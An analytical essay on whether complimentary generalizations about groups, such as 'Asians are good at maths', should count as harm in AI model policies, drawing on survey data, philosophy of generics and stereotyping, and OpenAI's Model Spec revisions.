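# Whether complimentary generalizations about groups should count as harm in AI model policies

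## What a complimentary generalization is, and what a rule could do about it

Someone who types "What are Asians good at?" into a chatbot is probably asking for a complimentary generalization, a statement that attributes a good quality to a whole social group. The usual answer is maths. Psychologists call a complimentary generalization that many people share a positive stereotype, and they have found that such praise can have negative effects on the people it describes. Some people consider the question friendly and the answer flattering, while others think the question invites stereotyping. Companies that build language models have different written rules for how a model should respond.

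Asian Americans themselves disagree about whether complimentary generalizations about them are bad. Pew Research Center's *Discrimination Experiences Shape Most Asian Americans’ Lives* found that 58% of Asian adults in the United States had met strangers who assumed they were good at maths and science. Pew also asked about the term "model minority", a label for the idea, current since the 1960s, that Asian Americans succeed through hard work and deference to authority. Only 44% knew the term. Of those, 42% called it a bad thing, 17% a good thing and 28% neither. Views differed greatly by age. Among those who knew the label, 66% of people under 30 thought it bad and 8% good, compared with 17% and 36% of people aged 65 and over. A developer who treats the label as an insult therefore takes a view that most of the younger group shares and many in the older group reject.

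The reasons people gave Pew differ as widely as the numbers. A woman of Korean origin, whose weakest subjects at school were maths and science, said of the label that "either way you lose". She said teachers were disappointed in an Asian pupil who did badly, and put it down to race when one did well. A man of Hmong origin didn't mind the label, because it "only tells me that I'm doing something right".

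Some groups also hear complimentary generalizations far more often than others. In *Praise can be a prison*, Zang and Collitt (2026) report for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, on a survey in which 51% of Asian Americans said they regularly encountered "positive" stereotypes, compared with 33% of Hispanic, 24% of Black and 8% of white respondents. The survey's examples were assumptions that someone is skilled, intelligent, quiet or soft-spoken. Few people would take "quiet" as a compliment, so the figures probably overstate how often people hear praise.

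### Five kinds of statement

One difficulty is that a user who asks "What are Asians good at?" could want any of at least five kinds of statement.

The most direct complimentary generalization is a generic statement, a sentence about a kind that specifies no quantity, such as "Asians are good at maths" or "Germans are punctual". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Generic Generalizations* shows that people's acceptance of a generic depends only loosely on how many members of the kind fit it. English speakers accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred carries it, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than nine in ten humans are. No word like "all", "most" or "usually" captures what a generic means. Someone who says "Asians are good at maths" is therefore not making a claim about any particular share of Asians. One Asian who is bad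 at maths does not refute the statement, so a user who gets a generic from a model has very little to check.

Psychologists also worry that generics may encourage essentialism, the belief that members of a group share a fixed inner nature that explains their traits. According to *childhood essentialism* (2025), people can believe this without knowing what that nature is, assuming only that it is internal, inherent and causally powerful. Essentialism differs from stereotyping, since a person can think Germans are punctual and attribute it to their schools. In *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026) found that parents' generic remarks about gender predicted essentialism in their children even when the remarks were neutral or contradicted the stereotype. They suggest that "That girl is great at soccer!" may do more good than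 "Girls are good at soccer too!" This predictive link doesn't establish cause, but it gives rule-writers some reason to consider a remark's grammatical form as well as whether it is complimentary.

A statistical claim is a sourced statement about an average or a share in a defined population. Pew's 58% is one, and if it is wrong, somebody can show that. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025), which presents a dataset for training stereotype detectors, puts such statements in a separate class called "information." The class includes true and false statements, as long as they don't overgeneralize. The paper's example of positive stereotyping is "Asians are good at math." Even so, anyone can read a table of averages and come away with a generic about the group.

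A reported stereotype describes a generalization as a belief people hold, without asserting it. "Many Americans think Asians are good at maths" can be true whether or not Asians are good at maths. Shejole and Bhattacharyya define a stereotype by four parts: the target group, the attribute, the relation between the two (such as "are", "love" or "eat"), and the community in which the belief is common. A reported stereotype names that community, which a bare generic such as "Asians are good at maths" leaves out.

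An account of a group's history or achievements explains particular successes by particular causes. One woman of Indian origin in Pew Research Center's focus groups said that Indian Americans are recent immigrants, that many had an education and opportunities in India, and that they kept their connections when they moved, whereas Black and Hispanic Americans had generations of oppression behind them. An explanation like this can be as flattering as any generic, but its reasons apply to people with a certain history. It doesn't imply that a child of Indian descent in Ohio has an innate talent for anything.

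The last kind is the celebration of one's own identity. A Nepalese immigrant told Pew that she proudly writes "Asian American" on job applications because everyone knows Asians as hardworking and loyal. Her wording is a generic, but it comes across differently because she is talking about herself and her own people. A language model belongs to no ethnic group, so it can at most join in when a user celebrates their own.

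### Representational harm

People who want to restrict complimentary generalizations usually appeal to representational harm, which is harm done by how a text or system portrays a group, rather than by denying people a job, loan or service. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) takes this concern from earlier research on search engines, arguing that stereotypes perpetuate social hierarchies and marginalise already disadvantaged groups.

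Praise fits awkwardly into the idea of representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from one standard definition, which covers systems that show some groups "in a less favorable light than others", demean them or fail to recognize that they exist. Calling Asians good at maths does not show Asians in a less favourable light, although it may show everybody else in one.

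Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft Research revise the definition to include praise. They start from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that distinguishes the words of an utterance, the act a speaker performs with them, and the effects in the world. In "Can you pass the salt?", the words form a question, the act is a request, and one effect is that someone passes the salt. Stereotyping, on this account, is the act of treating a group's members as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treating some trait, good or bad, as a mark of genuine membership. This includes the model minority myth and benevolent sexism, which praises women as warm, pure or in need of protection while supporting a restricted role for them. Corvi and colleagues also classify glorifying a group as a way of demeaning it, and give the example of describing people as "so brave in the face of so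 much adversity".

Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft define the harm as an effect, the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. They hold that this happens at the moment the system produces the text, because reproducing a picture of the hierarchy cements it further. This is a strong claim, because it means that if "Asians are good at maths" reproduces such a picture, a model that writes the sentence has done harm even if the reader disbelieves it or nobody minds. Chien and Danks, whose competing account Corvi and colleagues discuss, define the harm as bad effects on people's psychological states, such as stress or how they feel about their own identity. On their account, a rule against praise needs evidence about actual people, while anyone who accepts the Microsoft definition can condemn the sentence without such evidence.

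### Warmth and competence

Psychologists usually describe stereotypes on two scales, competence (how capable people think a group is) and warmth (how friendly and well-meaning they think it is). In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) asked 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts to rate 23 groups from 1 to 5 on traits such as "intelligent" and "confident" for competence, and "sincere" and "good-natured" for warmth. They asked the raters to report how American society sees each group rather than give their own opinions, so the results are reported stereotypes in the sense above.

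Asians were rated much higher on competence than on warmth. The gap was 1.07 points among the students, and only rich people had a wider one in that direction. Elderly people showed the reverse pattern, with warmth 0.96 points above competence. Warmth was low only in relative terms, since the students' average for the cluster of seven groups that included Asians was 3.12, slightly above the middle of the scale, compared with 4.04 for competence.

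Fiske and colleagues argue that the pairing serves to justify how people treat groups. People see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with their own as cold. Seeing a group as "nice but incapable" then justifies keeping it in a lower place, while seeing it as "able but cold" justifies resenting it. The link between status and competence has strong support, with students' ratings of the two correlating at 0.98 across the 23 groups. The link between competition and coldness has weaker support. It appeared when the researchers averaged over raters, but it was faint within most individuals' answers.

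If the theory is roughly right, a compliment about a group's ability often goes with an unflattering belief about its warmth, and models trained on human writing may have learned both. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) collected ratings of 34 regional identities from six language models. All six tended to score a region lower on competence when they scored it higher on warmth. The correlations ranged from −0.56 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and the latter was not statistically significant. The study measured the ratings models give when a researcher asks for them, so it doesn't show whether a user who hears the compliment also infers the unflattering belief.

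### What a rule could ask for

A developer can put a rule about group praise in a model behaviour policy, which describes how its model should respond, or in a content policy, which lists kinds of text that a service, platform or filter prohibits. In either policy, the rule could require any of five main things.

The model could refuse. Refusing when the request does not call for it is over-refusal, and so is giving an empty answer, such as that every group has many talents. The model could instead state the generic and add that individuals vary, but this caveat does not retract the generic, and users who see it every time may stop reading it. The model could replace the generic with a statistic, a piece of history or a reported stereotype, but only if it has the facts. It could also answer freely. Or the developer could restrict only what the model volunteers, so that users get what they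 ask for but the model adds no unrequested group praise.

These options require different kinds of enforcement. Many services run a safety classifier, a separate program that labels prompts or answers as allowed or prohibited. It can block an answer, but it cannot rewrite a generic as a statistic. The developer has to train or instruct the model itself to do that.

The model also has to know when a difference between groups is real and relevant. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term difference awareness for the ability to treat groups differently where facts or context call for it. One failure it describes is Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. It also separates descriptive questions, which ask about the world as it is, from normative ones, which depend on values, and notes that many fairness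 tests don't specify which kind they are asking. "What are Asians good at?" has the same ambiguity. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports that models still do poorly on such tasks, but disputes the usual explanation that they lack the ability. It proposes that they may have it and fail to use it, because they replace a hard question about fairness with an easier one.

### Seven requests

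The possible rules come apart on particular requests, and seven are enough to show where.

1. "What are Asians good at?" The user names no country, subject or measure, and any of the five kinds of statement would count as a reply.

2. "Why are Kenyan runners so successful?" The praise is already in the question, and it concerns runners, not Kenyans in general. A good answer gives causes. A careless one slides from some athletes to the nature of a people.

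3. "What are the average SAT maths scores by ethnic group?" The SAT is an American university admissions test. The user wants a statistical claim, and any ranking that flatters one group places another below it.

4. "List common stereotypes about Germans, good and bad." This asks for reported stereotypes, and the model can supply them without endorsing a single one.

5. "I'm proud to be Nigerian. What are we known for?" Here the user is celebrating and would like company. A lecture on the dangers of generalizing would be accurate and rude.

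6. "Write a reference letter for a nurse named Maria." Nobody has mentioned a group. The model may still fill the letter with warmth and devotion because the name suggests a woman, and since nurses do need to be caring, one letter on its own will not reveal whether that happened. Of the five options, the restriction on volunteered praise is the one aimed at this case.

7. "Which nationality should I hire for a coding team?" A compliment to one nationality could now cost an applicant of another a job, which goes beyond representational harm. As Wang and colleagues note, US federal law generally prohibits discrimination on protected attributes such as race and ethnicity, though with exceptions, among them qualifications that are necessary to the employer's business.

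## What developers' rules and content policies say

OpenAI once instructed its models not to reinforce stereotypes, but later removed that instruction from everything except its rules for voice. It publishes its model behaviour policy as the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "our formal framework for model behavior". The Spec governs only OpenAI's models. It contains dozens of worked examples, in which OpenAI rates possible answers to a user's message as compliant or as violations. Several are close to the seven requests, but none has a user asking what a group is good at, as in "What are Asians good at?" Any account of what OpenAI wants in that case is therefore an inference from similar examples.

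The rules describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models may not always follow them. In February 2025, OpenAI said that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that early adherence tests showed both progress and room for improvement.

### The 2024 instruction on stereotypes

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, published in May 2024, had three types of principle. Objectives were broad aims such as benefiting humanity. Rules were prohibitions that neither developers nor users could lift. Defaults described what the model should do unless a developer or user asked for something else. OpenAI addressed stereotypes in a default called "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate". Under this default, the model should treat all demographics equally and "avoid reinforcing stereotypes", and it "can celebrate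 or discuss differences".

OpenAI did not specify whether flattering stereotypes counted, but it gave two examples that help a little. In one, a user is proud to be Black, Asian, white or a member of some other group. The approved answer names no traits of the group and is simply "Great!", followed by a question about which aspects the user celebrates most. In the other, a patient wants to know what to ask "my nurse" before a procedure, and the wrong answer calls the nurse "her".

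The nurse example suggests that the instruction covered much more than hostile content, since "her" is neither an insult nor a compliment. If a pronoun could reinforce a stereotype, "Asians are good at maths" presumably could too. But the patient never asked about the nurse's sex, and the draft had no example of a user who asks for a generalization, such as "What are Asians good at?", and gets a stereotype.

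Under the 2024 draft, the safest answer to the question was probably one that discussed differences without asserting that Asians are good at maths, for instance by giving test results or explaining who emigrated from Asia and why. Reporting the stereotype, as in "many Americans think Asians are good at maths", might also have been acceptable, because another default was to avoid biased or loaded terms unless quoting them or attributing them to a source. OpenAI did not say whether a model can reinforce a stereotype by reporting it.

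How to apply the instruction depends largely on how one interprets "reinforcing", an effect that a model cannot observe. A reader using Corvi and colleagues' definition of representational harm could apply the instruction by looking at the answer alone, while one using Chien and Danks's would also need to know how the answer affected people. OpenAI intended the draft for researchers and for data labellers, the people whose ratings of sample answers guide a model's training. The labellers would have had to choose one of these interpretations or apply both inconsistently.

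When OpenAI published the draft, it had not yet used that version in training, although parts came from earlier guidance that it had used. Nobody can therefore attribute a particular refusal by ChatGPT in early 2024 to this wording.

The instruction was a default, so a developer or user could override it by explicitly asking for something else. A novelist, for example, could presumably ask for a character who talks in stereotypes. Under a separate exception, the model was never supposed to refuse to translate, summarize or analyse text that the user supplied, which would include an essay full of praise for Asians. When the model did refuse, OpenAI wanted it to do so in one sentence, without preaching.

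### What changed by October 2025

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* omits the words about stereotypes from the sentence about demographics. The model should still treat all demographics equally and can still celebrate or discuss differences. The section is now called "Love humanity". OpenAI made several other changes between the two versions that affect praise of groups.

| Subject | May 2024 draft | October 2025 version |
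|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in written answers | Avoid reinforcing them | No general instruction |
| Differences between groups | The model can celebrate or discuss them | The same permission, plus an instruction not to shy away from discussing them |
| A nurse called "her" | An example of reinforcing a stereotype | An example of an unnecessary assumption |
| Hateful content | A default that discourages hate, and a rule against slurs | A ban that no developer or user can lift |
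| Test scores by ethnicity | No example | A table of scores complies and a refusal does not |
| Style of refusal | One sentence, never preachy | Usually a brief explanation and as much help as the rules permit |

The nurse example keeps the same right and wrong answers, but its new title describes a different fault. In 2024, the problem with "her" was that it reinforced a belief about women and nursing. By October 2025, OpenAI had moved the example to a section about uncertainty and clarifying questions, where the problem is that the user hasn't stated the nurse's sex. This much narrower objection applies to a guess about one person, and it disappears once the user mentions that the nurse is a woman. It is not a reason to object to a statement about nurses in general, or about Asians.

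Supporters of restriction could fairly call this a loss, because the October 2025 version has no provision that clearly bars a model from writing "women are naturally caring" when a user asks what women are like. People who worry about over-refusal could reply that the old wording was too vague to follow, since nearly any statement about a group might reinforce something. The text alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had rejected the instruction or thought other provisions covered the important cases.

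Later updates probably did not restore a general instruction about stereotypes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update added a set of principles for users aged 13 to 17, and the August 2026 update covered teenagers again, the limits of the model's abilities, and how to handle false or unsupported premises. Neither entry mentions stereotypes, hate or fairness between groups. Both mention small changes without listing them, so OpenAI could have restored such an instruction without announcing it, but it probably would have announced that change.

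The August change on premises could affect how models answer questions that assume something good about a group. "What are Asians good at?" presupposes that several billion people share some distinctive talent. A model that treats this premise as unsupported might correct it before answering, or only correct it. By contrast, a model can check the premise of "Why are Kenyan runners so successful?" against race results.

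### Who can override what

Whether a provision matters in practice depends on who can override it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published that February, replaced the company's three types of principle with a ranking of instructions by authority. Platform instructions ranked highest, and neither developers nor users could override them. Developers' instructions came next, then users' instructions, and then guidelines, which could be overridden implicitly by context. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI wrote that it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at this lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. In September 2025 it renamed the top level "Root" and placed it above the system messages that OpenAI adds to conversations.

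Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes the spec's structure as a "5-level deontological chain of command", meaning that the model follows rules in order of rank instead of weighing consequences each time. A provision's level can therefore matter more than its wording. Mowshowitz had already argued about levels in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, which discussed the first draft. In one of that draft's examples, the model withholds a web address that a possibly malicious page told it to pass on. Mowshowitz objected that refusing on principle to give out addresses is annoying, and that such an instruction should be a default at most. The same reasoning would count against an unbreakable rule on group praise, since a user who wants a harmless answer could do nothing to get it.

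By October 2025, OpenAI had put its ban on hateful content and its section on fairness at the root level. The sentence about celebrating differences was a user-level default. "No topic is off limits", which tells the model not to avoid a subject just because it is sensitive or controversial, was only a guideline.

A travel company could build a chatbot on an OpenAI model and tell it to describe Italians as warm, generous hosts. Nothing at the root level clearly forbids this, so the model would probably comply. If the company told the chatbot to recommend tour guides by ethnicity, the section on fairness would forbid that, and the company could not override it. A children's homework service could steer its chatbot away from ethnic comparisons, because the provision that would otherwise keep the topic open ranks lowest.

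### Whether praise can demean

OpenAI's ban on hateful content covers slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes" protected groups, including those defined by race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability. On an ordinary reading, "Asians are good at maths" is none of these. OpenAI's examples all involve hostility or exclusion. One user asks for new taunts for a gay schoolmate, and another asks for reasons to put Christians into camps. In a different section, a user asks for racist jokes, and the model declines because it doesn't write content that insults people for their race or ethnicity.

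Corvi and colleagues count glorifying a group as a way of demeaning it. Under that definition, the ban would cover some compliments, and a labeller could find a violation in a gushing paragraph about disabled people. OpenAI doesn't define "demean", and its examples don't support this reading.

One example shows that the ban extends beyond insults. A user asks for an advertisement for a "fun and active" flatmate in Brooklyn, with no white people. In the approved answer, the model writes the advertisement but leaves out the racial exclusion, which it calls discriminatory. When the user wants to exclude parents, OpenAI expects the model to comply in full. The phrase "no white people" contains no slur and attributes no bad quality to anyone. By analogy, the ban could cover a flattering phrase used to exclude other people, such as "hardworking Asians only" in an advertisement.

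"Asians are good at maths" mentions no other group, but saying that Asians are cleverer than another group insults that group while praising Asians. The ban would cover the insult even if the sentence was meant as a compliment.

OpenAI also allows the model to depict hateful content for critical, analytical or educational purposes, as long as it does not endorse it. In a neighbouring section on extremism, a user asks for an example of propaganda calling an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes a line, labels it as antisemitic propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people. OpenAI rates a second answer as a violation because it quotes the same line without critical framing, calling it a common slogan of the time.

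The example suggests that a model may give a user a list of common stereotypes about Germans, good and bad. If it may quote genocidal propaganda with the right framing, it can surely report that people consider Germans humourless, and the flattering stereotypes need even less justification. For the worst material, attribution alone is not enough, since the answer that failed did attribute the slogan to a historical period. OpenAI gives no sign that a reported compliment needs such critical framing.

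### A table of scores and a proof by Maria

The section "Uphold fairness" contains the example most directly relevant to Asians and maths. A user asks for SAT scores broken down by student ethnicity and parental education. In the approved response, the assistant searches the web and cites the College Board, which runs the test. It gives average maths scores for high school seniors in 2024: 629 for Asian students, 532 for white students, 446 for students whose parents had no high school diploma and 470 for those whose parents had only a diploma. The response ends with a note that socioeconomic status, access to good schools and other factors influence the differences. OpenAI rates a refusal as a violation, with the comment "Unwilling to discuss facts".

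This example comes close to a direct ruling on the third of the seven requests, which asks for average SAT maths scores by ethnic group. It offers less guidance on "What are Asians good at?", because the user with the SAT question chose the measure, while this question leaves the choice to the model. If the model answers with SAT maths scores, it selects the one subject that the stereotype is about. The same table has Asian students 48 points ahead of white students in reading and writing, which is not part of the stereotype. Reporting both figures would be more informative than confirming what the user already expected.

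The approved answer also makes a statistical claim about a defined population, American high school seniors in one year, and does not conclude that Asians are good at maths. The closing note on causes discourages readers from attributing the gap to a fixed inner nature, though it is only one sentence after a column of numbers. The figures for parental education may discourage this more, because they show that scores also vary with something other than ethnicity. The answer includes those figures because this particular user asked for them.

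OpenAI is much stricter when a user is making a decision. The model should not discriminate or show a preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. In OpenAI's example, a user submits a proof of Pythagoras' theorem by a student called Mike, which gets 5 out of 5, and then the same proof by a student called Maria. Maria must also get 5, and a score of 4.5 is a violation.

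Both halves of the section apply to the question "Which nationality should I hire for a coding team?" The user could describe it as a request for facts about group differences, which the model shouldn't avoid. But the user would be using those facts to decide about individual applicants, and OpenAI tells the model to ignore irrelevant details in such decisions. A compliant model would most likely decline to rank nationalities and offer to help with a coding test or a job description, much as it writes the flatmate advertisement without the exclusion. This is an inference, because OpenAI gives no example that combines group averages with a hiring decision.

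### Refusing, hedging and answering

A model that refused outright to answer "What are Asians good at?" would break OpenAI's rules as of October 2025, unless a developer had restricted the subject. In a root-level section called "Assume best intentions", OpenAI tells the model never to refuse a request unless the ranking of instructions requires it, and no provision bans complimentary generalizations. "No topic is off limits" also supports answering, but it is only a guideline and so carries less weight.

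OpenAI also discourages empty answers. It tells the model to avoid excessive hedging, such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution," and it treats evasion as a violation. In one example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and the violating reply pleasantly describes a historic landmark but omits the 1989 massacre. A reply that every group has many talents is a far milder case, but it avoids the question in the same way.

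OpenAI also objects to lecturing. In one of its examples, a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, and the wrong answer brings up the nation's failings and the work that remains to be done for marginalized communities. OpenAI objects that this answer implies there is one correct way to celebrate. The example is probably the best guide to answering a user who is proud to be Nigerian and asks what Nigerians are known for. The identity example from 2024, which OpenAI kept, is less useful here because the model only asks a friendly question in return, while the Nigerian user has asked for information. The model could answer with novelists, musicians and films without making any claim about the character of Nigerians.

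So the model should answer, but OpenAI leaves it considerable freedom over how. When a request is ambiguous, the company generally prefers that the model make a reasonable guess and state its assumption. For example, a model asked about popular colleges in Rochester should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another Rochester, rather than start by asking which one. For "What are Asians good at?", this suggests the model could assume the question is about, say, Asian American students or the industries of particular Asian countries, give some facts, and invite the user to be more specific.

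The instruction to get facts right is the main rule that would keep a model from giving a user the unqualified claim "Asians are good at maths". It is a weak safeguard against a generalization that doesn't specify how many people it covers. A model could defend the claim by citing average SAT scores, and a critic could reject it by pointing to the many Asians who struggle with algebra. The instruction applies more clearly to "Asians are naturally good at maths", because "naturally" adds a claim about causes that the averages do not support.

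OpenAI's default is a balanced answer, but if a user asks the model to argue for a position, it should generally agree, wherever that position falls on the spectrum of opinion. In one example, the model writes an argument that Stalin was a good leader and includes a reminder of the millions who died. A user who wanted a speech arguing that immigrant families from Asia owe their success at school to a culture of hard work would presumably get it. The later version gives a model little reason to hesitate over whether the speech reinforces a stereotype, as it might have under the 2024 wording.

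### Praise that nobody requested

OpenAI's rules are most restrictive when the model brings up a group trait unprompted, and this is also where they still use the word "stereotype". In its rules for voice conversations, the company wants the model to speak in any accent a user requests while avoiding "exaggerated portrayals or stereotypes". A user who asks for an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent should get the accent and an ordinary explanation. Refusing is an error, and so is comparing the cloud to a tortilla factory, because that adds "stereotypical cultural associations".

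One of these examples contains a compliment. A user who has been hearing about Mount Everest asks the model to continue in a Nepalese accent. The wrong answer adopts the accent, calls the user "my friend" and adds that many brave sherpas help climbers to the top. Many listeners would consider that praise deserved, but OpenAI still rates the answer as a violation. It says the model changed the content when the user had asked only for a change of accent. That reason applies equally to compliments and insults, so it doesn't depend on whether praise harms anyone.

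In a similar example, a user in traditional dress asks for dinner recipes over video. In the wrong answer, the model suggests dishes from the culture that the clothes seem to indicate, which OpenAI calls "presumptuous and potentially offensive". In the right answer, it asks which cuisines or ingredients the user likes. The recipes are hardly an insult, and the user might have welcomed them, but the model had no sign that the user wanted their appearance to affect the answer.

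These examples support restricting what the model adds unprompted. This is easier to apply than the old instruction about stereotypes, because a labeller can compare the request with the answer and see whether the model added a group trait, without having to estimate the answer's effect on society. The approach is less useful when a user asks directly for a generalization, since the user has then requested the trait.

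OpenAI's instruction to ignore irrelevant details would seem to apply to the reference letter for a nurse named Maria, because her sex is irrelevant to her skill. But compliance is harder to test here than with the two proofs, where a tester can swap the names and compare two numbers. Two reference letters will differ in many words even if the name stays the same, so the tester would need many letters for each name and would have to decide in advance which words to count.

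## Philosophical arguments about whether praising a group wrongs anyone

When a user asks only for an accent and the model adds praise of sherpas, OpenAI can fault the praise as unrequested without deciding whether it hurts anyone. That reason doesn't apply when a user asks "What are Asians good at?" and wants the compliment. Anyone who thinks a model should still withhold it needs an argument against the praise itself. Philosophers have offered several, but most of them wrote about people who hold stereotypes. A language model is a program that produces sentences, so some of the arguments apply to it better than others.

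### Praise that hides the individual

In *Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (2004), the philosopher Lawrence Blum argues that all stereotyping has certain faults, even when the stereotype is complimentary.

1. A person who stereotypes a group sees its members through a narrow, rigid image, which may be flattering.
2. Such a person overlooks what is particular to each member, overlooks how much the members differ from one another, and feels more distant from them.
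3. Each of these is a moral fault, even if it has no further consequences.
4. Flattering stereotypes are therefore bad too.

In one of Blum's examples, someone who thinks of Asian Americans as hard-working, responsible students forgets that they also go to parties, fall in love and sometimes behave improperly. Blum does not think compliments are as bad as insults. Believing that a group is violent is much worse than believing that its members are good dancers, because the first belief produces fear and antipathy. But a compliment's history can make it demeaning. The image of Black Americans as good dancers arose under slavery, as part of a picture of slaves as happy-go-lucky and incapable of seriousness, and it still suggests physical rather than mental talent.

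The argument is weakest where it applies a claim about how people think to a sentence. Blum counts a generalization as a stereotype only if it is false or misleading and the person who holds it resists evidence against it. Blum imagines a woman called Marion who learns as a child that Black people are good dancers, meets many who aren't, and drops the idea. By Blum's definition, Marion had a mistaken belief but did not stereotype anyone. A user who reads "Asians are good at maths" might also drop the idea after meeting counterexamples, and a developer's rule can control the sentence but not whether the user resists evidence against it.

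Blum would probably reply that Marion is unusual. Most people who absorb a widespread stereotype keep it, and someone who expresses one without believing it can still help to perpetuate it. This last point applies well enough to a language model. However, it is a claim about consequences, so the third premise, which was supposed to work without appealing to consequences, no longer supports the conclusion.

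Erin Beeghly rejects the conclusion. She thinks it very likely false that stereotyping is always a moral or intellectual fault. A passenger who gives up a seat to an old man has formed an expectation from his age, and few people would object. Her dissertation, *Seeing Difference*, opens with someone who says "Asians are good at math" and is told "You're stereotyping," and she asks why that should be a criticism. In *What is a Stereotype?* she defines stereotyping descriptively, so that it is not objectionable by definition. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* she keeps the complaint that stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals but gives it a smaller role. Blum partly agrees. He accepts that a customer need not treat a cashier as an individual, but insists that the customer should still not stereotype the cashier's group.

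Some of this dispute is about words. Stacey Goguen points out in *Positive Stereotypes* that Blum may be describing a subset of what Beeghly calls stereotypes. The difference still matters to developers, because a program that detects stereotypes needs a definition of them. In the paper on their stereotype dataset, Shejole and Bhattacharyya repeat Blum's list of faults and cite Beeghly for the definition "universal generalization about a social group". Beeghly's own definition is much broader, and under it, detecting a stereotype does not show that anything is wrong.

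According to Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, Beeghly's 2025 book, *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, argues that no single objection fits every case, and that wrongs such as disrespect, harm and inequality often but not always occur together. Beeghly proposes that people identify the bad cases through wide discussion that includes those who have been stereotyped. Puddifoot doubts that this can settle a real disagreement, since almost everyone can claim that experience. For example, a developer who asked Asian Americans under 30 and those over 65 about the "model minority" label would get opposite advice from the two groups.

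Goguen thinks that some positive stereotypes do some good. "Immigrants are hardworking" can be a quick answer to "immigrants are lazy" for someone who has no statistics to hand. As a student, Goguen lay awake after a professor mused that women's brains might not be suited to logical categories, and she thinks a friend's retort that women are better organizers could have helped for a while. But she also discusses the image of the strong Black woman, which many Black women find encouraging but which can lead other people to assume that they need no care. Goguen concludes that condemning all positive stereotypes goes too far, but that people should use them only temporarily. A chatbot doesn't meet that condition if it gives the same compliment to everyone who asks.

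### What a generic adds to the evidence

Blum's argument is about how people think, while Sarah-Jane Leslie and the philosophers who follow her focus more on the form of the sentence. They argue that people accept a generic statement on weak evidence and then expect nearly every member of the group to fit it, so anyone who passes on a generic conveys more than the evidence supports. Philosophers call this gap inferential asymmetry, and Ralston lists it among the puzzles that generics pose.

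Suppose a teacher has 30 pupils of Asian descent, 12 of whom are excellent at maths, and tells a new colleague that "Asian pupils are good at maths". The colleague now expects about 30 excellent pupils. Neither teacher has lied or made an obvious mistake, but 18 children now have a reputation they did nothing to earn.

Wodak and Leslie add that a generic about a racial group communicates that the group is essentially different from another. Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, also distinguish descriptive generics from normative ones, which concern how members of a group should be. People who say "boys don't cry" usually know that boys do, and mean that they shouldn't. "Women are caring" can similarly be used to praise women who are caring and reproach those who aren't.

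The first premise is doubtful for compliments. In *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017), Leslie discusses sentences such as "sharks attack bathers", which speakers accept although very few sharks do. She argues that people accept them because they generalize readily from rare cases when the property is dangerous, harmful or appalling. Skill at algebra is none of these, so people probably want more evidence before they accept a compliment than before they accept a frightening accusation. The part of Leslie's theory that best explains prejudice therefore gives little support to a rule against praise. The second premise doesn't depend on danger, and experiments can test it directly for compliments.

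Jennifer Saul's *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* questions whether generics play a special role in perpetuating injustice. If a developer banned generics, a model could write "most Asians are good at maths" instead, which is hardly any better. A defender of Leslie could answer that a reader can at least ask what evidence supports "most". That is a modest advantage, and it is a reason to prefer a sourced figure to any vague quantity.

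### Whether a belief can wrong someone

A person might also do wrong just by believing the compliment, which philosophers call doxastic wronging. Rima Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, imagines a waiter called Spencer who has read studies showing that Black diners tip less on average than white diners, so he expects the Black diner in his section to tip badly. Spencer feels no ill will and has the figures right, but Basu holds that the belief itself wrongs the diner, not only any worse service that follows.

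Basu supports this with cases in which nobody suffers. A man whose partner cheats on him has a grievance even if he never finds out. A hermit who sees a photograph of someone called Sanjeev, and concludes that he smells of curry, wrongs Sanjeev although they will never meet, and even if Sanjeev has in fact just cooked curry. To extend the argument to compliments, a philosopher needs three premises:

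1. People owe one another something in how they think, as well as in how they act.
2. Someone who judges a person by race fails in this duty, even if the judgement is true and well supported.
3. A flattering judgement fails in the same way as an unflattering one.

These premises imply that a woman who assumes her Asian colleague is good at maths has wronged him. Basu's cases bear on the first two premises. Cécile Fabre defends the third in *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* (2022), arguing that whether a belief can wrong someone depends on neither its truth nor its tone. Her argument is in the tradition of Immanuel Kant's ethics, and she rejects Mark Schroeder's proposal to limit such wrongs to false beliefs.

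The obvious objection is that a belief held on good evidence wrongs no one. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, explain why the idea that beliefs can wrong people is puzzling even to those who find it attractive. Moral considerations have no bearing on whether a belief is true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for holding or dropping it. If the evidence is against the belief, the believer should drop it for that reason and doesn't need a moral one.

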